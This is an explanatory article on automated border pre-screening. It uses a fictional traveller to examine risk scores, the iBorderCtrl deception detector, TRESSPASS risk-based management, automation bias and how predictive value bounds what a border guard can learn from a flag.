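# Travellers, border guards and risk scores: who decides in automated border checks

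## The traveller, the border guard and the score

In automated pre-screening, software assesses travellers before a border guard does. It may run days before departure, on data from an airline or an application form, or within seconds at the crossing. Some systems return only a match or no match. Others combine several checks into a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a traveller is to break entry rules or pose a threat. The guard sees the score, or a mark based on it, then questions the traveller and decides.

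The traveller is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The border guard is the decision-maker, the person with legal power to decide. Canada and the United States call the guard an officer. The Schengen Borders Code, the shared rules of the European countries that have dropped border checks between one another, defines a border guard as any public official whom national law assigns to the border.

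### One traveller, step by step

Daniela Rojas is a fictional dental technician from Asunción who is flying abroad to stay with a cousin for three weeks. The airport where she lands is also fictional. Its procedure combines steps that real authorities use, but every number in her case is made up.

Daniela's data arrive before she does. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) describes two sets of passenger data that airlines hold in the European Union. Passenger Name Record data come from the booking and include the itinerary, the ticket details and the name of whoever booked. Advance Passenger Information comes from check-in. Carriers send both to a national Passenger Information Unit before the flight closes. Canada has a similar system. Its border agency received data on 33.9 million inbound travellers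 for risk assessment in 2019–20, according to the *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* by the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), the watchdog over the country's security bodies. In Daniela's case, the cousin bought the ticket, under a different surname, four days before departure.

Some countries also collect data through an application. The EU plans to do this with ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa. Applicants will state their occupation, education, certain criminal convictions and stays in conflict zones, and software will apply screening rules to their answers. ETIAS is not yet running. In August, Donmez (2026), in *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain*, reported that the official website was not accepting applications. By October, Rowland (2026),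 in *ETIAS*, thought it unlikely that the system would launch within the year.

Software then checks Daniela's passport against records of lost and stolen documents, her name against lists of wanted people, and her booking against patterns that officials associate with past violations. Suppose the first two checks add nothing to her score, but the late booking adds 30 points, the third-party purchase 25 and the route 16, for a total of 71. The system marks a traveller for attention when the score exceeds a threshold, which is 65 here. Daniela therefore gets a flag, a mark that shows the guard that a traveller exceeded a threshold or matched a rule.

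Rules and scores flag travellers differently. Canada's air programme uses what the agency calls scenarios, which are sets of indicators that its staff build from passenger data. The software compares everyone on inbound flights with each scenario and selects only those who match all of its parameters, so someone who matches all but one is not selected. In an additive score like Daniela's, one strong indicator can make up for the absence of another.

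An analyst may look at the case while the plane is still in the air. In the Canadian programme, a targeting officer searches government databases and open sources, including social media, and may ask other departments or the United States border agency for information. If the suspected threat is to national security, the officer must make that request. If the search removes the concern, the officer takes no further action, and the passenger presumably never hears of it. If the concern remains, the officer issues a "target", a notice to colleagues at the airport to refer the passenger for a longer examination. According to NSIRA, officers issued targets for 15 percent of the passengers selected for this fuller assessment in 2019–20. At Daniela's imaginary airport, the analyst finds nothing that explains the booking and leaves the flag in place.

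She lands, queues and reaches the first-line check, the standard check that every traveller goes through at the booth or gate. The guard has her passport, the flag and perhaps a minute. The guard asks who paid for her ticket and where she will stay, and can then admit her or send her to a second-line check (a referral). The third possible outcome is refusal of entry, a formal decision not to admit her, which only an authority with the legal power can make.

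*Regulation (EU) 2016/399 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the Schengen Borders Code, defines a second-line check as a further check that may take place "away from the location at which all persons are checked". Canada calls it secondary examination, and the United States calls it secondary inspection. It can range from a few more questions to a search. Canadian officers question the passenger in stages, starting from the details in the target and what the passenger says. They may search luggage or a phone if the case requires it and a manager approves. Daniela shows the guard her cousin's messages, the guard rings the cousin, and forty minutes later Daniela is through. She was a false positive, a traveller whom the system flagged although the suspicion was unfounded.

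If the suspicion had held, the case could still have ended without a formal refusal. CBSA (2025), in a briefing for a parliamentary committee, explains that an officer who believes a foreign national is inadmissible may let the person leave after withdrawing the application to enter. Officers did this 44,948 times in 2024. Alternatively, the officer writes a report for review by a second official, who may order the person's removal or pass the case to the Immigration and Refugee Board for a hearing. Officers wrote 4,357 such reports in 2024 on the more serious grounds, such as security and criminality. A withdrawal involves no formal removal order, so a count of formal decisions alone misses many of the people officers turned back.

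### What each of them knows, and who else has a hand in it

The traveller supplies data and answers, and usually sees neither the score nor the threshold. Yang and colleagues point out that a traveller may face a longer inspection or interrogation because of an automated flag without knowing what caused it. Daniela, for example, does not know that the purchase of her ticket is the problem, so she cannot know to bring her cousin's receipt.

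The guard knows that there is a flag and may see the number 71. But the guard usually did not choose the inputs or their weights, and may be unable to find out that the late booking counted for more than the route. The guard can add information the software didn't have, such as the traveller's answers, the papers in her bag or the result of a phone call. This takes time with the traveller, and guards in some places now have less of it. NSIRA found that self-service kiosks at Canadian airports had reduced officers' ability to assess people in person, and that CBSA had come to rely more on assessment before arrival. CBSA counted 70.4 million travellers in part of 2025, of whom 29 million used a kiosk.

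Several people Daniela will never meet also influenced her forty minutes at the border. A developer chose which data the software uses and how it combines them. A guard who disagrees with the result can only disregard it, because nobody at the booth can change how the software was designed.

Another official set the threshold. Daniela would be flagged at a threshold of 65 but not at 75, even though nothing about her would be different. A lower threshold catches more people who intend to break the rules but also stops more who do not, so whoever sets it decides how many false positives the airport will accept. The usual measure of the result is positive predictive value, the share of flagged travellers for whom the suspicion is correct. If four of every hundred flagged travellers have broken a rule, the value is 4 percent. A guard who does not know that figure has little basis for judging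 how much weight to give a flag when the traveller gives a plausible answer.

An analyst can also, in effect, make the decision to refer. A Canadian target is a notice to refer a passenger, issued by a targeting centre before the passenger reaches the booth. NSIRA states that it does not mean anyone has found the passenger in breach of the law. Nobody who talks to the passenger at any length makes a judgement until the second-line check. The same agency leaves the choice to refer to the officer at some land crossings, where officers see the output of the Traveller Compliance Indicator, which gives people a "compliance score" according to CIC News (2025).

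### Identity matching, watchlists and risk scores

People often use "automated border control" to mean three different things. This causes a good deal of confusion because the three fail in different ways, and the guard has different means of noticing each failure.

The most familiar automated check is identity matching at an e-gate, the self-service barrier at many airports. The gate first checks that the passport is authentic. It then compares the traveller's face or fingerprints with the data stored in the passport, and finally checks that the traveller has permission to enter, for example a valid visa. If the biometric comparison fails, a guard does it by eye. The gate can fail to recognise the rightful holder or accept an impostor. The guard can correct the first error because both the traveller and the photograph are there to compare.

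Watchlist matching compares a traveller's name or face with a list of people whom the authorities are looking for. Lai (2020), in *Risk Assessment in the Face-based Watchlist Screening in e-Borders*, describes two possible errors, matching an innocent traveller to someone on the list and failing to match a wanted person. The photographs on such lists vary in quality, and the authorities often cannot do much about that. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) reported that automated gates were already sending about three in ten people to an officer, and estimated that a facial watchlist could raise that to five or more in ten. Those figures are six years old, so they are not a reliable guide to how current gates perform. A watchlist match is a claim about who the traveller is, and a date of birth or a second document will often settle whether it is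 correct.

A risk score, by contrast, measures how closely a traveller resembles people who caused trouble before, or who fit an official's idea of trouble. The traveller may be on no list at all. For example, Yang and colleagues report that since 2015 the Dutch foreign ministry has used a system that calculates a risk score for short-stay visa applicants from variables such as nationality, gender and age. Dutch authorities investigate applicants with a high score, which can delay them by months. A guard cannot disprove such a score by checking a passport or photograph, because it is an estimate of what someone may do later. The guard can at most collect facts that make the suspicion more or less likely. The division of responsibility between guard and machine is therefore hardest to define for risk scores, which is why they are the subject here.

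The boundaries are less clear in practice. European Passenger Information Units screen passengers against both profiles and watchlists, and Yang and colleagues class both as risk assessment. A watchlist match can also be one of the inputs to a score. The EU-funded pilot iBorderCtrl combined identity checks, document checks, automated lie detection and risk assessment in a single system. A guard who sees only the combined result may be unable to tell a doubtful face match from a suspicious travel pattern.

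### Deciding or confirming

If the guard at the booth finds Daniela's explanation convincing but still refers her because of the flag, the guard is showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. But a guard who has no other evidence may be sensible to follow a flag, provided that flags are right often enough to justify it.

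Selective adherence is a related tendency to follow a machine's advice more readily when it agrees with what one already believes, including stereotypes. A guard who does this may override the flag on a traveller who looks like a business visitor but act on the same flag for Daniela. Such a guard overrides the machine fairly often, so they could look quite independent in the statistics.

Public statements do not establish how strong these tendencies are among border guards. Canada's border agency told CP24 that its indicator "does not replace officer judgement" (*Border agency expands use of tool to identify ‘higher-risk travellers’*, 2025). In the same article, Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor who works on responsible AI, expected officers to defer to it anyway. Both could be right, because the agency was describing who it had assigned to make the decision, while Bagheri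 was predicting how those officers would behave.

Guards who decide for themselves and guards who merely confirm the score can agree with it equally often. Two guards at neighbouring booths might each refer every flagged traveller. If one listens to the answers and finds a reason for concern each time, while the other has stopped listening, their records will still be identical. The difference would show only when the score is wrong and the traveller's answers or papers reveal it, because the first guard is then more likely to decide differently. The same holds for travellers without a flag, who are usually the great majority. A guard who waves all of them through has left the decision to the threshold as much as one who refers everyone above it.

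## How the score is built and what the guard sees

Whether a guard can do more than confirm a score depends partly on what the screen in the booth shows, and when. iBorderCtrl, an EU research project, is a useful case because it combined several kinds of check into a single score for each traveller. It ran from September 2016 to August 2019 with thirteen partners, including universities, technology companies and national border forces, and the EU paid the full cost of €4.5 million. The system was for people from outside the EU who cross its land borders by road, by rail or on foot. Volunteers tried it in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

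### From the webcam to the booth

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decisions, obtained a technical description of the system through an access-to-information request and quotes from it in *iBorderCtrl*. Travellers began at home by opening an application, typing in their personal details and uploading their passport, visa, tickets, hotel booking and any vehicle details. They then sat in front of a webcam and answered questions from an animated border guard.

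The designers matched this figure to the traveller's gender and language. According to a publication quoted by AlgorithmWatch, the software would also choose which questions to ask, and the figure could act sceptical when an answer seemed incorrect. This might well make an honest traveller more nervous while software was checking their face for signs of lying.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) describe the scoring method in *The politics of deceptive borders*. The software cut the video into one-second segments and turned each into 38 numbers, for features such as a blink of the left eye, reddening of the face or a movement of the head. One number recorded the person's gender. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples, then estimated whether the segment was deceptive. Its examples came from 32 people who played a truthful or deceptive role in a laboratory.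 Those playing a deceptive role got false identities and packed a suitcase with a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. The software dropped segments with facial expressions it could not classify and averaged the estimates for the rest to score each answer. Researchers dispute whether any detector of this kind can work.

By the time the traveller received a QR code, the system had made a first estimate of risk. According to *AI-controlled checks to boost security and speed up traffic at EU borders* (2019), it flagged potentially illegal crossings at this stage so that guards could check them more closely. Travellers marked as low risk could expect only a brief review of their papers.

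At the border the traveller handed over the code, and the guard's portable unit or terminal retrieved everything from the pre-registration. The guard used the same application to enter documents and take fingerprints, a palm-vein scan and an image for face matching. Brzozowski reported in *EU Set To Test AI Guards To Protect External Borders* that the device compared the pictures from the pre-screening with the passport and with photographs from earlier crossings. Vehicles got an extra check for hidden people. Another module could connect to European border databases and, if the traveller agreed, collect data from Twitter.

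The results went to the Risk Based Assessment Tool, which recalculated the traveller's risk from the separate checks and any other available data. The Border Guard User Application, shown on the guard's screen, then retrieved what the technical description calls the "risk score per traveller".

Brzozowski quotes the European Commission on the next step: "Only then does a border guard take over from the automated system." The guard was already there taking fingerprints, so this is not quite right if taken literally. But the software did the assessing up to that point, and the guard's own assessment began once the score was available. Keeley Crockett of Manchester Metropolitan University, where the deception detector came from, stressed the limits of the software: "It does not make a fully automated decision. It provides a risk score."

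The two statements are consistent, because the Commission was describing the order of events and Crockett the power to decide. Together they describe a guard who makes the final decision but sees the score before asking a question. That role fits less well with another of the project's aims, which was to reduce "subjective errors by human agents", according to *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, a report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. A guard who knows of this aim has a reason to distrust their own judgement when it differs from the score.

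No known publication from the project explains how the tool weighted its inputs. CORDIS names only the family of methods, multi-criteria decision analysis. These methods compare options on several criteria, and a simple version gives each criterion a weight and adds up the results. A member of the European Parliament went to court to see another project document, parts of which are blacked out. AlgorithmWatch lists the headings of the blacked-out passages, including "proposed risk indicators" and "proposed risk thresholds". Someone therefore proposed thresholds, but outsiders cannot tell who had the authority to set them or whether anyone at the crossing could change them.

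The weighting may not have been fixed. A separate analytics tool searched the collected data for new patterns, which the assessment tool could then use. A guard who had learned over some months what a score of 0.3 usually meant might not notice if the meaning changed.

It is also unclear whether the screen broke the score down into its parts. The guard had the passport in hand and ran the scans, so would presumably notice if the fingerprints did not match. But the interview had taken place before the journey, out of the guard's sight, so the guard depended entirely on the screen for that part of the score.

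### What one number hides

As an invented example, suppose the score were the average of only three checks, on the document, the face and the interview, each giving a result from 0 (no concern) to 1. One traveller presents a passport that looks forged but passes the other two checks, with results of 0.9, 0 and 0. Daniela has a genuine passport and a face that matches it closely, but she fidgeted through the webcam interview. Her results are 0, 0.1 and 0.8, so both travellers score 0.3.

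The guard should treat them differently. With the suspected forgery, the guard should examine the passport under a lamp and ask for a second document. Where the traveller is staying hardly matters yet. With Daniela, the guard can leave the passport alone and ask about the trip. A guard who sees only 0.3 doesn't know which to do and, with a minute per traveller, will probably ask both the same general questions. Someone with a forged passport and a well-prepared story would easily get through that conversation.

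The choice of weights matters too, as the same two travellers show:

| Weights | Suspected forgery | Daniela |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Half on the document, a quarter on each other check | 0.450 | 0.225 |
| Half on the interview, a quarter on each other check | 0.225 | 0.425 |

With a threshold of 0.4, equal weights flag neither traveller. Weights that favour the document flag only the suspected forger, and weights that favour the interview flag only Daniela. Whoever picks the weights decides which kind of suspicion counts, and a guard who sees only the total cannot see that decision.

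Averaging also makes a forged passport look safer as the system adds checks that the traveller passes. If the designers add a fourth check, say of palm veins, and the person with the doubtful passport passes it, the equally weighted score falls from 0.3 to 0.225. Designers can avoid this by flagging anyone who exceeds a limit on a single check, regardless of the other results, though that will usually produce more false positives. iBorderCtrl may have done this or something more sophisticated, since multi-criteria decision analysis includes many methods besides averaging.

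The deception detector, at least, averaged its ratings over each answer. If an answer lasts ten seconds and the network rates two of them as fully deceptive and eight as truthful, the answer scores 0.2. An answer rated slightly suspicious, at 0.2, in every second gets the same score. Averaging therefore removed some detail before the interview results reached the assessment tool.

### A single signal, or a score with instructions

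A system that measures only one thing avoids some of this. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe AVATAR, an earlier interview kiosk, as an automated lie detector based on eye-tracking. The team behind it tried an early version with border guards from several EU countries in 2012, and it was also tried on the southern border of the United States. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik mention the kiosk only briefly. They do not say what it passed to officers or who set its threshold, and they note that little is known about how such pilots turned out. Still, an officer who receives a result from an interview machine knows that it concerns the interview, is unlikely to mistake it for a passport check, and can ask the same questions again.

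Ronchi (2020), in *TAS*, proposed the Trust Assessment System as a "black box" that would take in bookings, visa applications, social media posts, sensor readings at the crossing and the traveller's history. It would output a single Traveller Trust Score, with some instructions on how to interpret it. The score would place each traveller in a group for lighter or heavier checks. Data collection would start when a person bought a ticket or applied for a visa, long before a guard questioned them.

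Instructions could give a guard some of the detail that a total leaves out, depending largely on their wording. "Ask about the hotel" would help, but "treat with caution" would add almost nothing to the number. The number also needs explaining. Ronchi calls the trust score an index "directly correlated to the potential risk" of the traveller, which taken literally means that the most trusted traveller is the most dangerous. He presumably means only that the two are related, but a guard glancing at a dashboard has to know at once whether 80 is good or bad.

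A traveller's risk level would depend on three things, one of which is how much information the authorities have received from or about that traveller. Someone with nothing to hide who prefers not to share much could therefore look riskier than a smuggler who shares a lot, and the guard could not tell why from the total. Ronchi's technical description leaves open who would set the boundaries between the groups, and whether a guard would have to justify treating a traveller differently from the rest of the group.

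### Risk-based border management

TRESSPASS, another EU research project, built on iBorderCtrl's results for land borders, according to CORDIS. It worked out in much more detail who should decide what. The project studied risk-based border management, in which a traveller's checks depend on the risk the authorities assign to that person. It contrasted this with the present rule-based approach, in which general rules determine the checks.

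The plan in TRESSPASS's *D1.2a Conceptual Model (public version)* (2021) divides the work among four levels. The EU or a national government is the "risk owner", which decides how much risk is acceptable and answers for the risk that remains. The heads of the border agency turn that decision into profiles of the travellers whom guards should stop. Managers below them design the checks and monitor whether the profiles are still adequate. The guards carry out the resulting rules. TRESSPASS left politicians to decide whether the EU or its member states should own the risk.

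So in this design, the threshold is set far above the guard's level. A guard has neither the information nor the mandate to make the trade-off between security, waiting times and money. In one of the project's fictional examples, a state has such strong economic reasons to welcome residents of certain trusted countries that it accepts whatever risk they pose and drops the checks on them.

This answer is clearer than anything public about iBorderCtrl, but it leaves the guard with little to decide. Guards would learn which profiles matter and follow the protocol for each. TRESSPASS raises the question of whether applying rules in this way is decision-making or just "acting according to protocol".

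Other documents from the same project leave the decision to the guard. In TRESSPASS's *D9.8 Updated framework for assessing direct ethical, legal and societal impact* (2021), the software sorts travellers into risk categories, which the operators may use to decide what to do. In TRESSPASS's *D8.5 Lessons Learnt from Pilots* (2021), the guard's decision remains the "foremost and final" one. The project's documents are consistent only if they refer to different decisions. The protocol could determine who gets a longer check, much as a target does in Canada's air programme, while the guard decides whether that person may enter. The guard's decision would then come too late to spare a false positive like Daniela the longer check.

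In a TRESSPASS experiment in April 2021, Dutch border guards judged fictional travellers, ten with their existing system and ten with each of two new interfaces. Both new interfaces added risk scores and the indicators behind them, drawn from a confidential list of 34 signs of bad faith and 11 of good faith. The guards found the positive and negative indicators useful and wanted the more important ones highlighted. With a display like this, Daniela's guard could have seen that the late booking counted against her, and might have asked about it first.

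In a focus group, the guards also said they would rather have this information during the interview than before it, to prevent bias. The experiment compared different screens, but not early and late scores. It also used written stories instead of real people, which left out the posture and manner of speaking that guards normally rely on. This evidence therefore does not show whether a later score leads to better decisions.

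Showing the score late would also achieve less than it seems to. In the airport process that TRESSPASS simulated, travellers register at a kiosk, which sends most of those rated bona fide or neutral to the automatic gates and those rated mala fide or unknown to a guard. The guard can then infer from a traveller's arrival that the software found something wrong or had too little information, even if the screen doesn't show a score.

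Sending a random sample of bona fide travellers to the desk weakens that signal. The guards in the pilot accepted an arrangement that would send 10 to 30 percent of them there. In the middle scenario of the project's simulations, which rest on educated guesses, the system rates 40 of every 100 travellers bona fide, 45 neutral, 5 mala fide and 10 unknown. If all the neutral travellers use the gates and a fifth of the bona fide ones join the mala fide and unknown ones at the desk, the guard meets 23 people, five of them rated mala fide. Without the sample, it would be five out of 15. The guards were much more reluctant to let most neutral travellers through unseen. Those travellers would cross the border on the software's rating alone.

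TRESSPASS also had a tool that analysed a traveller's behaviour during an interview, but it used the tool at a different stage from iBorderCtrl's detector. iBorderCtrl's interview was part of pre-registration, whereas TRESSPASS kept its tool for second-line interviews with travellers whom the system had already rated as high risk. There a guard conducts the conversation and can compare the tool's result with what they have just heard. This difference is more useful than the one TRESSPASS itself drew, which was that its tool only supported human decisions, because Crockett had said much the same about iBorderCtrl.

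*D9.9 Ethical Guidelines for Decision Makers* (2021) contains the TRESSPASS project's ethical advice. Its "decision makers" are the people who would decide whether to introduce such a system, not border guards. In 2021 no border was using TRESSPASS, and there was no comprehensive legal basis for doing so. The first three of the ten guidelines are preconditions for everything else: compatibility with the law as it develops, effective protection of fundamental rights (including ways for travellers to seek redress), and independent oversight with the power to impose sanctions. The other seven cover matters such as proof that the system works, preference for verified data over what travellers enter themselves, and public debate.

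Two of them directly concern the score. The eighth calls for care in choosing and weighting the indicators, which at least treats the weights as an ethical choice rather than a technical detail. It refers readers to an assessment of each indicator, but access is restricted, so the public cannot examine the reasoning. The ninth concerns whether risk-based checks should apply to migration at all or only to serious crime and terrorism. TRESSPASS urges special caution here, though the Dutch experiment used irregular migration as the threat in its test case.

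### When the guard disagrees

None of the ten guidelines covers what happens when a guard disagrees with the score, including whether the guard has to record an override, explain it or get a supervisor's approval. No public information about iBorderCtrl answers these questions either, and the passages on automated decision-making in two of its documents are among those blacked out.

This gap matters because a small difference in paperwork could change what guards do. If guards have to explain an override but not a decision to follow a flag, following the flag is easier, and at a busy booth that may be enough to sway them in doubtful cases. Requiring no explanations at all would leave guards freer, but then nobody could later tell a considered override from a careless one, or find out that a particular indicator keeps flagging the wrong people.

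Designers could instead ask for a short reason for every referral, including those that agree with the score. This would take time at the booth, and guards might soon fall back on stock phrases, but it would still help reviewers see whether a guard made the decision or merely confirmed the score. The notes would also help managers in the TRESSPASS model, who are supposed to notice when a risk profile is out of date. Guards who keep hearing innocent explanations for the same indicator are the first in a position to know.

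## What a score can tell the guard

A guard inclined to disagree with a flag needs to know how often flags are right. The developers of iBorderCtrl's deception detector, which rated travellers' faces during the webcam interview, published enough figures to estimate this. The 2018 figures are now out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any score.

### The detector's test in 2018

O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues tested the network on the same 32 volunteers who had supplied its examples (*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, 2018). Seventeen had a deceptive role and 15 a truthful one, and each answered 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?" The animated border guard was not finished, so the volunteers saw a still picture of a man in uniform and heard a synthetic voice, and a researcher clicked to start each question. The recordings yielded 86,586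 one-second segments.

To find out how well the network would classify strangers, the team trained it on data from 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. On average, the network correctly classified 75.56 percent of the truthful person's data and 73.67 percent of the deceptive person's.

The network's accuracy varied widely across the nine pairs. In one test it classified all the data from both people correctly. In another it was right about all of the truthful person's data but only 10 percent of the liar's, so the liar would have looked honest almost throughout. For one truthful volunteer, it was right about only 38 percent of the data. Nine pairs are too few to show whether people the network misjudges this often are rare.

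The team also reported accuracies above 96 percent, but those tests used a network trained on other seconds of the same interviews. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the network had learned some characteristics of the people it was tested on. A traveller at the border is normally new to the system, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

Even those figures may be too high. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik suspect overfitting, where a network learns peculiarities of its examples that do not carry over to other people. Segments from one interview resemble each other, so tens of thousands of segments from 30 people are much less informative than they look. The two critics could not confirm their suspicion because they did not have the data.

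The uneven mix of volunteers is another worry. Seven of the ten women played a deceptive role, compared with ten of the 22 men. Because the network received each person's gender, it could have learned to rate women as slightly more likely to be deceptive. O'Shea and colleagues accepted that the mix might have influenced the network and planned to record more people.

A weak detector does less harm if it has little weight in the combined score. In a follow-up paper, *Deception in the eyes of deceiver*, members of the same team (Khan, Crockett and colleagues, 2021) write that iBorderCtrl's risk tool gave technically immature components little influence and ignored results based on poor data. It remains unclear how much a bad interview could change the total score. The detector's figures are for a flag based on the interview alone.

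### Lie detection in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems are also less accurate with unfamiliar people and settings. *DecepGPT* (2026) presents a system that correctly classified 87.8 percent of a set of courtroom clips. When its developers trained it on two collections of recordings and tested it on a third, its accuracy averaged about 60 percent.

Competitions on unfamiliar recordings have produced similar results. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of 21 teams in the first contest reached 62.4 percent. According to *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the winner of the next contest reached 71.35 percent and the two runners-up between 57 and 58. The runners-up also had very low scores on F1, a measure that drops when a system misses many lies or raises many false alarms. This suggests that they found hardly any lies and were accurate mostly because they called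 people truthful.

A video model may score well on courtroom clips without detecting lies. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trained two kinds of video model on courtroom clips and on laboratory recordings. The models reached 75 and 82 percent accuracy on the courtroom clips, but only 54 to 55 percent on the laboratory recordings, where guessing would get 50. The courtroom collection has just 56 speakers and takes its labels from the verdicts, so a model could do well by recognising a speaker or learning how losing defendants usually look. In the laboratory, each of 80 people told two truths and two lies, so recognising a face didn't help.

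Researchers have much more evidence on software that analyses only words. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled 3,653 models from 25 years of research and found an average accuracy of 74.4 percent, assuming equal numbers of truthful and deceptive statements. Accuracy was up to about five points lower on new datasets, and large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical ones. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. Loconte and colleagues think accuracy has a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent.

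The 2018 averages are therefore close to the results researchers still get by analysing words, but higher than those for software that analyses strangers' faces. None of these studies tested real travellers at a border, who may have more to lose than volunteers and more practice telling their story.

### From accuracy to predictive value

Roughly half the volunteers in the 2018 test lied. With an even split and the accuracies from that test, a flag would be right about 75 percent of the time. At a border, where most people presumably tell the truth, a flag from the same detector would be right much less often, because even a small error rate among the many truthful travellers produces many false flags.

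Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much worse. It combines the accuracy of a test with the base rate, here the share of travellers who lie. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik apply it to 1,000 travellers of whom 50 lie. The detector flags 73.66 percent of the liars, or about 37 people. It also flags 24.45 percent of the 950 truthful travellers, or about 232. Only 37 of the 269 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 14 percent:

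(0.7366 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7366 × 0.05 + 0.2445 × 0.95) ≈ 0.137

Before the interview, there is one liar for every 19 truthful travellers. The system flags liars about three times as often as truthful travellers, so among those flagged there are about three liars for every 19 truthful travellers.

If only one traveller in 1,000 lies, the predictive value drops to about 0.3 percent, or some 330 truthful people flagged for each liar. A flag would be right half the time only if about one traveller in four were lying. That is hard to imagine for a whole queue, though perhaps not for a group guards have already picked out for other reasons. A tool like this is therefore more useful in second-line interviews, where the TRESSPASS project wanted to use its own, than as a first filter. iBorderCtrl's public documents do not include any estimate by its designers of how common lying was.

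The formula needs the share of people the network flags, but O'Shea and colleagues measured how much of each person's data it got right. The calculation uses the second figure in place of the first, which the test does not fully support. If the system had judged each volunteer by the majority of their data, it would have flagged seven of the nine liars and one of the nine truthful people, with the data for two more truthful people split evenly. Those rates are roughly similar to the ones used in the calculation, but with so few people the true rates could be quite different.

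A detector can also catch most liars and still be nearly useless to a guard. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which an older Google model, gemini-1.5-flash, judged whether recorded people were lying. In one study, the model recognised 85.8 percent of the lies but only 19.5 percent of the truths (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*). With 50 liars among 1,000 travellers, such a model would flag about 43 of them along with 765 truthful people. Its predictive value would be 5.3 percent, barely better than the 5 percent expected from picking travellers at random.

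A guard who sees the number behind a flag might learn a little more. The 2018 detector scored each answer from −1 for truthful to +1 for deceptive, and provisionally classed anything from 0.05 upwards as deceptive. Scores of 0.06 and 0.9 would both have counted as deceptive, although an answer that scored 0.9 is presumably more likely to be deceptive. O'Shea and colleagues do not break the accuracy down by score, so it is impossible to say how much more likely.

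### What the guard's own judgement adds

Khan and colleagues write that detectors of this kind should operate only with a human in the loop. Whether that makes the result more reliable depends on what the human adds.

Suppose that, after talking to travellers and looking at their papers, a guard suspects 60 percent of liars and 20 percent of truthful people, whether or not they were flagged. These rates, like all the guard's rates here, are invented. If the guard refers only the flagged travellers they also suspect, they refer about 22 liars and 46 truthful people. That makes 32 percent of referrals correct, compared with 14 percent if the guard referred everyone flagged.

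Suppose instead that the flag makes the guard more suspicious, and the guard then suspects 80 percent of flagged liars and 50 percent of flagged truthful people. The share of those suspicions that are correct falls to about 20 percent. If the guard always agrees with the flag, the share is 14 percent, the same as for the flag alone.

| Guard's response to the 269 flags | Liars referred | Truthful people referred | Correct share |
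|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 22 | 46 | 32% |
| Becomes more suspicious because of the flag | 29 | 116 | 20% |
| Always agrees | 37 | 232 | 14% |

The guard who always agrees catches the most liars, but the airport could get the same result by sending flagged travellers straight to the second-line check. The guard in the middle row is harder to recognise because they override almost half of all flags.

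The independent guard does better because their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The guard's suspicion is also three times as common among liars as among truthful people, so it triples the odds again, from three liars for every 19 truthful people to nine for every 19. This works only if the guard is no more likely to suspect flagged truthful travellers than other truthful travellers, and the same holds among liars. Statisticians call this conditional independence. The guard and the detector can still agree often, because both flag liars more often than truthful people.

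Hiding the flag until the guard has formed a view would remove only one cause of dependence. If both the detector and the guard react to nervousness, they will pick out the same nervous people even if the guard hasn't seen the flag. Suppose the guard suspects 40 percent of the truthful travellers whom the detector flagged and about 14 percent of the rest. The guard still suspects 20 percent of truthful travellers overall and 60 percent of liars, but only 19 percent of referrals are correct. Daniela, who fidgeted through her webcam interview, would probably fidget at the booth too. Her cousin's messages are more useful to the guard because the detector did not analyse them.

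The guard in this example is also unusually good if they judge by demeanour alone. Lin and colleagues and Miah and colleagues both cite a figure of about 54 percent for how often people correctly tell lies from truths. A guard at that level might suspect 44 percent of liars and 36 percent of truthful people, which would raise the correct share only from 14 to 16 percent. Guards can do better because they don't have to rely on demeanour.

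### When the score is low

The detector leaves 731 of the 1,000 travellers unflagged, and about 13 of them are lying. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik put the share of truthful people in this group at 98.2 percent, only 3.2 points higher than the 95 percent among all travellers. A low score reduces the chance that a traveller is lying from one in 20 to about one in 55.

How many of those 13 the guard notices depends on how attentive the guard remains. A guard who still suspects 60 percent of liars will notice about eight. If a low score reassures the guard so much that they suspect only 20 percent, they will notice about three. With only the brief check that iBorderCtrl planned for low-risk travellers, the guard would have little chance to notice anything.

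Relaxing also has a benefit. If the guard's suspicion of unflagged truthful travellers fell from 20 to 5 percent at the same time, 108 fewer of them would face further questions, and saving that effort is one of the reasons for having a score. But guards rarely find out about the liars they miss. A truthful person whom they refer by mistake usually explains the matter in the second-line check, whereas a liar with a low score leaves the airport. Over time, a guard sees plenty of evidence that high scores can be wrong and almost none about low ones. Checking a random sample of travellers with low scores would help correct this, provided the check is thorough enough to uncover a lie.

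### Referral costs less than refusal

A defender of the system could reasonably reply that a predictive value of 14 percent is acceptable because a flag leads only to a few more questions. That argument depends on how serious each of the two errors is compared with the other. For face watchlists, Lai proposes giving one weight to misidentifying a wanted person and another to wrongly matching an ordinary traveller, with both depending on national security policy and the current threat.

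The same approach works for scores. If 14 percent of flagged travellers are lying, there are about six truthful people for every liar. Referring all of them is worthwhile if missing a liar is more than about six times as bad as giving a truthful person a longer check. Many people would accept that if the check is short. Refusing them all entry would turn away about six honest travellers for each liar stopped, and someone refused entry can lose a job or miss a last visit to a parent. If only 0.3 percent are lying, there are 330 truthful people per liar, and even referral is hard to defend unless the lies are likely to hide something very serious.

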